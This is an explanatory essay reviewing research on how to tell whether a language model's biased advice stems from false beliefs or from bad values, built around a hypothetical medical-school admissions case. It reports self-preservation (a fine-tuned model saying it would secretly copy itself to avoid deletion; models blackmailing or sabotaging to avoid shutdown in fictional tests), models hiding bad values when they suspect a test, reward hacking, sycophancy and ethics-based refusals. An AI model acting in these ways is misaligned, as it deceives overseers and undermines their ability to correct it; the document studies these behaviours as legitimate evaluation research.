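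They conclude that inferring preferences requires what they call normative assumptions, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The claim that a model undervalues women's interests therefore depends on more than a record of the model's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. This does not make the claim arbitrary, because people often agree about what others want and so presumably share some of these assumptions.

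### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Some researchers have written such assumptions down and used them to infer beliefs and preferences at the same time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied simulated agents walking through a grid of streets to find a place to eat. They assumed that an agent

- chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(α · EU), where EU is its expected utility and a higher α means fewer mistakes;
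- updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule;
- may discount a reward that is *d* steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + *kd*), which can make it give in to temptation when a reward is close.

They also assumed that, before any observations, every value within set limits was equally likely for each unknown quantity.

In one example, an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café, and a noodle shop in the area is closed. The agent may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed, or it may have taken the longer route to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. The method leaves both explanations open but shows how belief and preference constrain each other. If the agent was confident that the noodle shop was open, its route makes most sense if it also liked noodles a lot, but the route is no evidence of how much it likes noodles if it did not think the shop was open.

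Evans and colleagues also showed 50 people three walks by an agent, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. Their method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 percent of the people agreed that she did. The margin of error was 7 points, so that result is not clearly different from an even split, but it suggests that people do not just assume that someone prefers whatever she chooses most often.

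*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used a similar approach to model how people infer what others believe and want. In one scenario, a student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck would be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears.

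Baker and colleagues assumed that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally, and plans efficient routes with occasional mistakes. They also assumed that each step carries a small penalty and that his tastes stay the same throughout the walk. Across 73 scenarios, their model's inferences correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements of what the student wanted and at 0.78 with their judgements of what he believed. A version in which the student already knew where every truck was could not predict people's judgements of his beliefs at all, and its correlation for his desires fell to 0.72. Ignoring the possibility that he has a false belief therefore also distorts inferences about what he wants.

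These methods avoid the absurd explanations because they assume that an agent usually takes the better option by its own standards, which rules out an agent that always takes the worst. Baker and colleagues excluded five of their original 78 scenarios from the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved as the agent in them did. Their results also measure agreement with human observers, who could share a mistaken assumption about the agent. Assuming approximate rationality is riskier for a language model than for a hungry student. If what a model says and what it does come from poorly connected parts of its training, as some of the evidence on reward hacking suggests, there may be no single set of beliefs and values that explains both.

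The student's walk also suggests looking at how someone seeks information and responds to it. Because he went to look and turned back when he saw what was there, observers could say much more about what he believed and wanted than if he had gone straight to the Korean truck.

### Evidence that can break the tie

A researcher can change what an agent knows and watch how its choices change. In an experiment by Bohren and colleagues, some participants, the "workers", answered a set of questions. Others, the "employers", saw profiles of 20 workers and said how much they would pay to hire each one. Employers earned more when the workers they hired had answered more questions correctly, but the profiles did not show anyone's results. Employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men.

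Americans received lower offers than Indians despite having done equally well, so researchers using the usual method would have concluded that employers were prejudiced against Americans. Women had done worse than men by more than the difference in wages, so the same method would have led researchers to conclude that employers were prejudiced against men. But when Bohren and colleagues asked employers what they believed, employers wrongly expected Americans to do much worse than Indians and women to do only slightly worse than men. The false belief about Americans explained most of the wage difference between Americans and Indians. The remaining prejudice, if anything, was against Indians. Employers then learned the true averages and made offers to ten more workers, and these offers changed in the direction expected if they were correcting their mistakes.

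Bohren and colleagues suggest that giving people accurate information can also distinguish those who simply lack information from those whose beliefs mask animus, since employers in the second group are unlikely to change their offers when they learn the truth. But an employer who changes an offer in the right direction may still be prejudiced, since the mixed model also changed its recommendation.

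Lu (2019) proves in *Bayesian Identification* that changes in information can in principle reveal both beliefs and utilities, even when utilities depend on the state of the world. The researcher needs to know how often an agent makes each choice in two situations, one strictly more informative than the other. UC Irvine's announcement of Lu's talk on the theory, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), lists two assumptions: the agent is Bayesian, and new information changes its beliefs but not its tastes. The second assumption can fail. A vivid account of a woman's struggle to qualify might lead a model to give women's careers more weight, and this change in its values would look like a correction of its beliefs. A plain table of completion rates is less likely to have this effect.

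A questioner who asks for a verdict on stipulated facts does not have to convince the agent that they are true. The dean could ask what the school should do supposing that 80 percent of women finish. This fixes *p* at the same value for every model, provided that the model reasons from the supposition rather than from its actual beliefs. He can then vary the threshold to estimate *w*.

A separate report of belief gives *p* directly, but how much it reveals about *w* depends on the reported value. If a model reports that *p* is 0.8 and still advises against admission at the threshold of 0.3, its *w* must be no more than 0.375. If it reports that *p* is 0.2, its advice reveals nothing about *w*, because even a model that gives women full weight would advise against admission. A model that reports a false belief may therefore also have bad values. The model also may not report its belief honestly.

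Asking questions in which the agent's aim is already clear can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, gives chess as an example of a task with a known reward. If a player who wants to win gives away her queen for nothing, she has probably missed something. Similarly, when a model is asked to forecast how many doctors a mixed class will produce, the weight it gives to women's interests should not affect its answer, as long as it is trying to be accurate.

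Evidence from inside an agent can separate explanations that fit the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Bob can beat her very strong hand only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls, matching his bet and ending the hand. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that he will probably lose. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning pair. Alice would make the same choice in both cases, even though her beliefs and values would be completely different.

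If Alice were a computer program, we might separate her beliefs from her values by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, and the numbers inside a language model have no names.

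## Tests that separate ignorance from bad values in a language model

A dean cannot tell ignorance from bad values just by reading a model's letters of advice, but he can learn more by questioning the model. He can give it the school's records, ask it to suppose the records were different, or describe male applicants instead of female ones. All three models oppose admitting women, but they respond differently to these changes. The misinformed model underestimates how many women finish the training, the discounting model undervalues their careers, and the mixed model does both to a lesser degree.

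Few researchers have tested models in this way. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts on cases, and three-quarters compared the verdicts with a reference answer. About half asked for justifications, and 41 percent checked whether a model's judgements were consistent. Only three examined whether a model could tell that it needed more information, an ability we would want in a model that is unsure about completion rates.

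*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzin et al., 2026), a *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind and several universities, calls for tests of whether a model gives appropriate answers because it recognises the considerations that matter and combines them properly. Good answers alone do not show this, because the model may be imitating moral reasoning it has read. The paper also notes that many considerations can bear on one case and that moral views differ between cultures.

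The co-authors want a test to use cases the model has not seen, in several wordings and formats, and to vary both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them teaches. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie is part of planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's answer should change when the party is added but not when the day changes. In the school's case, the answer should depend on completion rates, but not on sex once two applicants have the same prospects.

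### Checking that the attitude is stable

The first step is to ask the model the question in many wordings, as if from different people, and in a new conversation each time. This establishes whether there is an attitude to explain. It does not tell the three models apart, because all of them should oppose admission throughout. Format alone can change a model's answer. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and her co-authors cite a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same question.

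*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) measured stability on a large scale, using 114,745 pairs of prompts that a language model wrote from the sections of Wikipedia articles that deal with controversies. One prompt in a pair might tell a model to explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers, and the other to explain why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. A second model scored how far the two responses agreed, and the average was converted to a scale from 0 to 100. A model that always argued whichever side it was given would score 0.

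Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 68.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3, while GPT-4o scored 24.6 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19.5. A model without post-training scored 7.4. Reasoning at length before answering made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's score but raised one Qwen model's from 42.9 to 57.4.

Refusals complicate the comparison because refusing both prompts counts as full agreement and refusing only one counts as half agreement. Haiku 3.5 refused 30 percent of prompts and Sonnet 4 refused 7 percent. Excluding every pair with a refusal, they average about 71 and 69, so refusals do not explain why they scored so much higher than the GPT models. However, Sonnet 4 also responded to almost a quarter of the prompts with a statement that it had too little information, and two such replies can count as agreement without expressing any view.

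A low score may also result from role play. The prompts tell the model what it believes, and it may treat this as a debating exercise. Many models that would advise a dean to admit women will still write the best case against admitting them if he asks for it. To find out what a model would advise, he should ask it what the school ought to do. A high score is no evidence of good values, since a model that defended sweatshops in response to both prompts would score very high.

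### Asking for reasons and checking them

Next, the dean asks the model for its reasons and picks out the factual claims. He checks each claim against the records to see whether it is true. He also asks the model about each claim in a new conversation that does not mention admissions, to see whether the model believes it.

The misinformed model writes in its letter that few women finish, and it gives the same low figure in the other conversation. The discounting model might cite only the shortage of places, or it might cite poor completion rates in the letter but correctly give the rate as four women in five in the other conversation. The mixed model gives a rate of two in five, which is too low but does not fully explain its advice. If admitting someone has to be worth 0.3, anyone who gave women's interests full weight would admit a woman with a 40 percent chance of finishing.

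The second conversation is necessary because a false claim in the letter may have come from the dean. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models challenge false claims, using seven models, five languages and 2,685 false statements adapted from exam questions. In some prompts, the researchers asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms related to it, or a professor asked for academic papers. Most of the models challenged false statements less often when the statements were part of a request, and the seven models together did so in only 65 percent of their responses to requests. They were also less likely to challenge a statement attributed to a textbook than one attributed to a friend. So if the dean writes "since few women finish, please draft a policy", the model may build on his claim even though it would have called the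 claim false if he had asked whether it was true.

When models did object, they were often unclear, and 29 percent of responses to requests mixed the objection with praise or agreement. The researchers showed responses to 300 people. English and German speakers reliably lost confidence in a claim only when the response explicitly said it was wrong, without any affirmation. Even then, fewer than half of their ratings marked the false statements as inaccurate. Chinese speakers changed their minds significantly only when the response affirmed the claim and then objected indirectly. A dean who skims a long letter for the model's view of completion rates could easily miss the line in which the model disagrees with him.

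A model may invent the reasons it gives. Lazar observes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that current models can easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately record how they reached the answer. The best check is whether the stated reason predicts what the model does in other cases. If poor completion rates are really why it opposes women, it should also advise against men from a town whose students rarely finish.

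A model's account of how it weighed a decision deserves similar caution. In *Crocodile Tears* (April 2025), Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu ran 60 trials with four models, using scenarios from an earlier study of people. In one, a chief executive can afford to invest in workers' safety or in protecting the environment, but not both. The models rated choices between two moral values as much harder than choices between a moral value and an ordinary one such as profit, with average difficulty ratings of 4.69 and 2.30. People also find the first kind harder, but they tend to split about evenly between the options, while the models chose with more certainty. A model's statement that it found the decision to exclude women agonising is therefore weak evidence that it gave their interests much weight.

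### Supplying the facts

In the information test, the dean gives the model the true completion figures and asks for its advice again. The misinformed model should reverse its advice, but the discounting model should not. The mixed model may reverse too, although it still undervalues women's careers.

Before he interprets the result, the dean should check that the model accepted the figures, for example by asking how many doctors a mixed class would produce. If the forecast has not changed, the model's beliefs probably have not changed either, and its advice after seeing the figures reveals little about its values. (Refusing to accept good evidence can itself be a mark of prejudice.)

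The significance of a reversal depends on how often a model with bad values would also reverse. Suppose the dean starts out thinking that ignorance and bad values are equally likely. He expects a reversal 90 percent of the time if the fault is ignorance and 10 percent of the time if it is bad values. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ignorance after a reversal is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

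Now suppose that the model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with its user whatever the evidence. It takes the figures as a hint that the dean wants to admit women, and so a model with bad values reverses 60 percent of the time. The same observation now gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The dean has learned very little. He would have learned more if the model had stood firm, which happens 10 percent of the time under ignorance and 40 percent of the time under bad values. That result would have lowered the probability of ignorance to 0.2. Running the same test again would not help much, because he would mainly learn how often this model reverses, not why.

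The calculation also leaves out the mixed model, which is misinformed and also has bad values. Suppose that all three models are equally likely at the start, that none is sycophantic, and that the mixed model reverses its advice as often as the misinformed one. After a reversal, the probability is 47 percent that the model is only misinformed, 47 percent that it is mixed, and 5 percent that it only has bad values. A reversal is therefore good evidence that a false belief affected the advice, but poor evidence that the model's values are sound.

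Sycophancy is likely enough that the dean should measure it. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* connects it with training that encourages models to match their users' beliefs. Models trained this way sometimes favour appealing answers over true ones. The dean can separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of his own wishes with two more conversations. In one, he supplies the figures but says he hopes to keep the school for men. In the other, he supplies no figures and says he hopes to admit women. A misinformed model that cares about the facts reverses its position only in the first conversation, while a sycophantic model reverses only in the second. He can also use how often models reverse without evidence to judge roughly whether to use 10 percent or 60 percent in the calculation.

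Haas and colleagues worry that a model may abandon an appropriate answer when someone objects to it, or may reach the appropriate answer only after someone supplies supporting evidence. The first behavior is a clear sign of sycophancy. The second is harder to interpret when the dispute is about facts, because a misinformed model should change its answer when it gets the evidence.

Someone with enough control over the model can also try to reduce the sycophancy. *Pushback in a Haystack* made models begin their responses with "Wait a minute", which led them to challenge false statements more often. In English, some models challenged them as often as when asked directly whether a statement was true. But some models also challenged true statements more often. If a model still reverses its advice when its response begins this way, the evidence is more likely to be the reason.

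### Stipulating the facts

In the stipulated-facts test, the dean tells the model to suppose that four women in five finish, then asks what the school should do. The misinformed model recommends admitting them, even though its own estimate is still one in five. The discounting model advises against it. The mixed model's advice depends on how scarce places are, so the dean should repeat the question for several levels of scarcity.

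A model may lose track of the supposition and answer from its own beliefs. The dean can check by asking, on the same supposition, how many of 100 women would qualify. If the model's answer is about 20 when it should be 80, its advice isn't based on the supposition. The cause may be weak reasoning, which can make a model with good values appear to have bad ones. A model can also infer from a supposition which answer the dean wants, so he should test other suppositions, including that only one woman in five finishes, in which case all three models should advise against admission.

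Varying the competition for places gives an estimate of a weight only if the model's answers change in a sensible order. Lazar describes a test of this in which his group wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome, ordered from least to most worth choosing. When asked about the ladders directly, models agreed with the intended order about 97 percent of the time. The models then chose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. Better versions should have won more often if the models' preferences were coherent, but they did not always do so. On the group's measure of coherence, the best models scored between 70 and 80 percent, and a model without post-training scored 10 percent.

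A model can know that one outcome is better than another without consistently giving it more weight in a choice. The point at which a model's advice switches from yes to no is only a rough measure of the weight it gives to women's interests. The dean should ask the model many times at each level of competition and look at how the proportion of yes answers changes across levels.

### Swapping the group

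The dean then describes male applicants with the same record, competing for the same number of places. If he says that four in five of each group finish, the misinformed model admits both groups, while the discounting model admits only the men. The mixed model admits both groups when a place has to be worth at least 0.3, but only the men when it has to be worth at least 0.5.

The prompts must state the completion rates. If the dean changes only the names on an application, the misinformed model will assume that the woman is less likely to finish, so it will favour the man, as the discounting model would. A swap that leaves out the relevant facts can show that a model treats two groups differently, but not whether the cause is a false belief or a low regard for one of the groups.

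Swapping the group also helps identify weak reasoning. A model that cannot work out what an 80 percent completion rate implies should make the same mistake about men. But a model that gives too little weight to everyone's career will pass the test, because it treats men and women the same. To find that fault, the dean has to compare the weight the model gives to careers with some independent view of what a career is worth.

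If a model refuses to help a woman get round a rule that bars her from medical school, the refusal may reflect its attitude to rules rather than to women. Swapping the applicant's sex can test this, because a model that defers to every rule would also refuse to help a man barred by a rule against men. Lazar and two colleagues tested how models respond to requests to evade unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody, and compared these with requests that a model should refuse. GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate, while Grok tended to help with both. Gemini and Claude distinguished between them noticeably better.

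### Trying new cases

The last step is to check whether a change in the model's advice carries over to cases the dean has not mentioned. Once the misinformed model accepts the completion figures, it should also change its advice about scholarships and a dormitory for women, since that advice depended on how many would finish. The discounting model does not change its advice, and it can be expected to give women's interests too little weight even where completion rates are irrelevant, such as in deciding whose complaint about a dangerous laboratory to investigate first. The mixed model's advice improves on the scholarships but not on the complaints.

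The new cases should not look much like the original one, because a model may have learned what answer people expect about admitting women to medical school. The dean could ask instead about apprentices in a bell foundry, with the same completion rates and number of places. Haas and colleagues discuss an unusual case of sperm donation within a family. If a model condemns it for reasons that apply to ordinary incest, it has probably recognised a familiar topic without considering how this case differs. A model could also reach the right answer by recognising a familiar topic, and only a case in which the familiar answer is wrong would reveal this.

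### Whether the model notices what matters

If a prompt states that rejected women will lose the careers they want, the model's answer cannot show whether the model would have thought of this loss itself. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice morally relevant features. Six models and a group of ordinary people read short stories. For each story, they identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

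The first experiment used 12 published stories whose writers had already picked out most of what mattered. Judges rated four of the six models above ordinary people at identifying the relevant features, and rated none of the models significantly below them on any task. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new stories with morally loaded language removed and the relevant features scattered among irrelevant details. Judges rated three of the six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, significantly below ordinary people at identifying what mattered. The gap was largest for Claude, whose answer a judge would be expected to prefer to an ordinary person's about 41 percent of the time. The other three models did not differ significantly from ordinary people, and neither did a group of professional philosophers.

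None of the models did significantly worse at giving reasons for the features they had identified, or at reaching a conclusion. This suggests that they failed to notice some features, which is closer to moral ignorance than to indifference. But the test used only 12 stories, and the judges may have responded partly to differences in style. The researchers also compared the best human answer to each story with each model's first answer, which favoured the humans.

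A larger experiment by some of the same researchers suggests the opposite. Lazar reports that they generated 1,000 cases and asked models to identify the morally relevant features with and without distractions, such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat transcript. The models picked out much the same features either way, although a very small model did badly with distractions. Lazar thinks that noticing what matters in written cases may be basically a solved problem, but he acknowledges that the test may be too easy to reveal differences between capable models.

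The larger experiment is better evidence that irrelevant details no longer distract capable models than that these models notice everything that matters. It compared each model's answer with the same model's answer to a version without the distracting details, so a model that failed to mention what rejected women lose in both answers would still do well. The prompt also told models to look for morally relevant features, which a dean asking for an admissions policy would not do.

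In one conversation, the dean describes the school at length, mentions in passing that several women have spent years preparing to apply, and asks for a policy. In another, he gives the same description and asks which features matter morally. If the model mentions the women's loss in neither conversation, it probably has not recognised that the loss counts. If it lists the loss but writes a policy that ignores it, the more likely fault is indifference, or a failure to apply what it knows when nobody asks. If it lists the loss only after the dean has corrected its view of completion rates, it may have expected the women to fail and so seen no loss to list.

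Some moral mistakes may be so widely shared that a model's developers and testers make them too. In a small informal experiment, a researcher asked three Claude models and two OpenAI models, ten times each, to name present-day taboos that might deserve to be questioned. The models often named real taboos, though GPT-4o did poorly, and some answers were views that many people already defend openly. The researcher scored the answers by his own judgement, and the models may have been repeating lists from their training data. A model that succeeds can at least describe a norm without endorsing it, but naming a taboo does not show that it can work out whether the taboo is justified. A sycophantic model will also question norms when a user asks it to, so the experiment does not show that a model would do so unprompted.

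### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may give the answer it thinks the testers want. This is a bigger problem for finding bad values than for finding ignorance. The discounting model can recommend admitting women whenever it suspects a test, because it knows what a fair adviser would say, but the misinformed model cannot give a correct completion rate that it does not know. A model with bad values that suspects a test is therefore likely to look as if it had none, or as if it had only been ignorant if it pretends not to have known the figures.

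A model can fairly easily recognise the steps above as a test, especially when successive prompts differ only in an applicant's sex. The dean can make the test less obvious by mixing the swapped applications with hundreds of ordinary ones and asking the model to rank them all. Lazar suggests building tests of moral sensitivity from the logs of real AI agents at work. Researchers can also sort a model's answers by whether it wrote that it might be in a test, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. If the model ranks women lower in its everyday work than in the tests, the everyday rankings are the better guide to its values.

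### What internal representations could add

Probes of a model's internal activity could help with several of these problems. A probe could estimate whether the model represents women as likely to finish while it writes the letter. This would distinguish a false figure the model believes from one it has made up to support its advice. A probe might also detect that a model suspects it is being tested when it hasn't written this.

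Researchers could also change the model's internal estimate of completion rates from one in five to four in five and see whether its advice reverses. This would test the effect of new information without telling the model anything. Because the model would have no new hint about what the dean wanted, sycophancy would be a much less likely explanation for a reversal.

This would require a reliable way to find the representation and change it without affecting others. Probes for truth have failed on sentences that contain "not", so a probe that reads completion rates correctly in simple sentences may fail in a long letter. Altering what a model represents about women's completion rates might also change what it represents about women in general, including how much their interests count, and the result would then be as ambiguous as before. Gupta and colleagues also point out that researchers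 lack tools for measuring whether one neural representation contradicts another or follows from it. This makes it hard to check whether a model that represents women as likely to finish also represents something incompatible with that.

The weight a model gives to different people's interests is harder to detect than its beliefs. Researchers can train a belief probe on sentences they know to be true or false, but they have no similar list of these weights. They could train a probe on the model's choices, but choices reflect both beliefs and values, so they might mistake a low estimate of women's prospects for a low regard for women. To avoid this, they could train the probe only on choices where the prompt specifies the completion rates, and then check whether its readings predict how the model treats women when completion rates are irrelevant.

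## Correcting missing information and correcting values

Once the dean's tests have shown whether a model lacks facts or undervalues women's interests, its developer can choose from several remedies for that fault. Some methods can correct either one, since training documents can contain statistics or moral principles.

### Putting the facts in the prompt

The simplest remedy for ignorance is to put the school's records in the prompt. This takes almost no effort, and the dean can see exactly which figures the model has. But the correction lasts for only one conversation, and the model may stop using the records before it ends.

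*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) studied how firmly models hold such beliefs. The researchers tried to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B believe false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts written by another model. Llama then relied on these claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often gave them up when a second model argued against them over four turns. The dean's figures are true, so they should be easier to defend, but a sceptical colleague might still talk the misinformed model back into the estimate it learned from its corpus.

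In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get a model to treat claims in its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of invented claims, with each document's claim in a special field of the prompt. They then filled the field with claims the model had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the new claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9 percent before training to 86 percent after training on 10,000 claims. The model still abandoned the claim under pressure more often than one trained on documents about that single claim.

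Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a failure if it named the prompt as its source, because they wanted the model to treat the claim as ordinary knowledge. For an admissions adviser, though, naming the source is useful, because a dean who reads "the records you supplied" in the letter has a chance to notice that he pasted in the wrong table. A model trained to treat whatever appears in a certain field as true would accept the wrong table just as readily.

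### Training the facts into the model

A developer can make a lasting correction by continuing pretraining, which means training the model to predict new text that contains the missing facts. If there is too little real text, the developer can use synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model generates thousands of documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues started from a detailed description of a world where the claim was true. A model then planned, drafted and revised textbooks, news articles and other documents set in that world. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to discourage it from raising the claim in unrelated conversations. The model applied the claim more widely after training on diverse documents than after training on paraphrases of the description.

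Three kinds of tests measured how deeply the model believed a claim. The first checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that involved it only indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The second checked whether the belief survived a debate, or a prompt telling the model that it had just been trained on something false. The third used probes to check whether the model represented the claim internally as it represented true statements.

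Across 24 false claims, beliefs from documents held up under pressure much better than beliefs from prompts, but how well they held up depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes could still distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, though not the most plausible ones. The claim that four women in five complete their training is quite plausible, so this method should work on the misinformed model unless its corpus contains an overwhelming number of contrary claims.

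The method can have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about one false claim got worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that does not exist. They did not establish whether documents about a true claim would have the same effect.

A belief can also pass the tests and still not have the effect the developer wanted. A model that learns to reward-hack may start misbehaving in other ways, but telling it during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to instill that belief beforehand, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even in a debate. But after further training taught it to reward-hack, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the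 documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

Other documents worked as intended. They described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences, a link the model had not made before. After the model learned to reward-hack, it reasoned more in terms of consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. They used only one model and one training environment, but their result is a reason to check the misinformed model again after any later training, because it might state the correct completion rates while keeping an old association between women and failure.

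### A fact with moral consequences

Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual claims and left moral beliefs for later work. An informal experiment from August 2026 came closer to testing how facts and values connect. The researcher trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, on 6,903 synthetic documents about an invented research body, the Machine Cognition Consortium. According to the documents, the consortium assessed 14 advanced AI systems with long-term memory in 2027 and concluded that 11 of them were moral persons whose interests gave them claims on the people who used them. The trained model scored highly on the tests of belief depth, but so did the original model when the researcher put a description of the finding in its prompt.

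The researcher then asked ten questions, each in five versions, about an AI that had stolen from its user's bitcoin wallet. The AI's excuse was that it deserved payment for degrading work. Another model judged whether each answer was more sympathetic to the human or to the AI. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the trained model did so in 38 percent of its answers. Putting the finding in the prompt had a much larger effect.

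Next, an automated auditor put the model through seven scenarios, five times each, in conversations of up to 30 turns. The largest change came in an interview about the welfare of AI systems. The trained model called itself a moral person, though it was not one of the systems in the story, and in one conversation it said it would secretly copy itself to another server to avoid deletion. It said it would not disable its own shutdown, which it considered illegitimate. It behaved much as the original model did in five other scenarios, including one about deleting the memory of a long-running AI and one about choosing whether a human or an AI should get a scarce resource. The seventh scenario was uninformative because the trained model started inventing results from its software tools.

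The experiment suggests that a new fact can change a model's value-laden behavior, at least when the fact is obviously relevant. The model's values may have stayed the same. If it already gave weight to the interests of persons, learning that some AI systems are persons would make it more sympathetic to them. The effect of the prompt supports this reading. A prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the sympathy must have come from dispositions the model already had, though one of these may have been a tendency to go along with whatever the prompt implied.

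But the "fact" was partly a moral claim. Unlike an AI's score on a memory test, the statement that an AI's interests create claims on other people is a moral verdict, and here it came with the authority of a prestigious institution. The model may have deferred to that verdict without connecting it to anything it already valued. The experiment was also small, with one base model and a single story for the 50 questions, and some of the audit's comparisons used only four conversations with the original model. The model that judged the audit also marked the trained model down for insisting that the consortium existed, so part of the change in the welfare interview reflects fabrication rather than a new attitude to AI.

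### Training on answers, principles and reasons

The discounting model needs a different kind of training. A developer could train it on pairs of letters to the dean, teaching it to prefer the one that gives women's interests their proper weight. The developer could also train it on documents that state and discuss a principle, for instance that a career matters equally whoever loses it, or on examples that explain why the loss of a career matters.

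In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared training on good conduct with training on good conduct plus reasons. In fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, which reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons for declining, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

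The most efficient training material, in which an AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, was quite unlike the test. Three million tokens of this material worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in less familiar situations more often than later models did.

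These results favour training on reasons but do not isolate its effect. Much of the benefit of the advice came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. The rate of misconduct was 19 percent without that step. Rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the explanation. Anthropic was also testing its own methods on its own models.

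It is unclear what kind of fault the training corrected. Some models that chose blackmail had recognised the ethical problem, calling it a "gray area", but went ahead because they thought the stakes were high. They seem to have given the ethical problem too little weight. But Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's earlier safety training, mostly on ordinary chats, had not taught it how to behave when acting on its own, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Misconduct was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model had good dispositions but did not always apply them when playing another character.

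Training on documents helped here too, with discussions of Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs reducing blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Jose and Stastny report that when researchers at OpenAI tried a similar method, its effects often disappeared after further post-training and did not extend to more realistic tests. The documents or the later training may explain the difference, so developers should test whether the effects last. Even Anthropic's models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

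### Whether attitudes lead to conduct

A developer who teaches the discounting model to say that women's careers matter also needs it to act on that view. *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (1a3orn, 2025) tested whether a model that learns moral attitudes will refuse requests that conflict with them, even if its training includes no such refusals. Pretraining text already contains many examples of chatbots refusing to help with murder or bombs, so the experiment used attitudes that chatbots do not usually have.

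1a3orn first trained a small Mistral model to have Catholic attitudes, using 6,000 questions and answers. Ordinary questions made up 45 percent of these, and another 45 percent were answered from a Catholic point of view, without refusals. In the remaining 10 percent, the assistant refused for reasons unrelated to morality, for example because the question was gibberish. The trained model refused about 80 percent of some 40 requests that a Catholic might object to, such as a request for arguments in favour of abortion, but only 8 percent of 40 unrelated requests. When 1a3orn left out the non-moral refusals, the model refused only about 17 percent of the objectionable requests, so it seems to have needed some examples of refusal before it could refuse on moral grounds.

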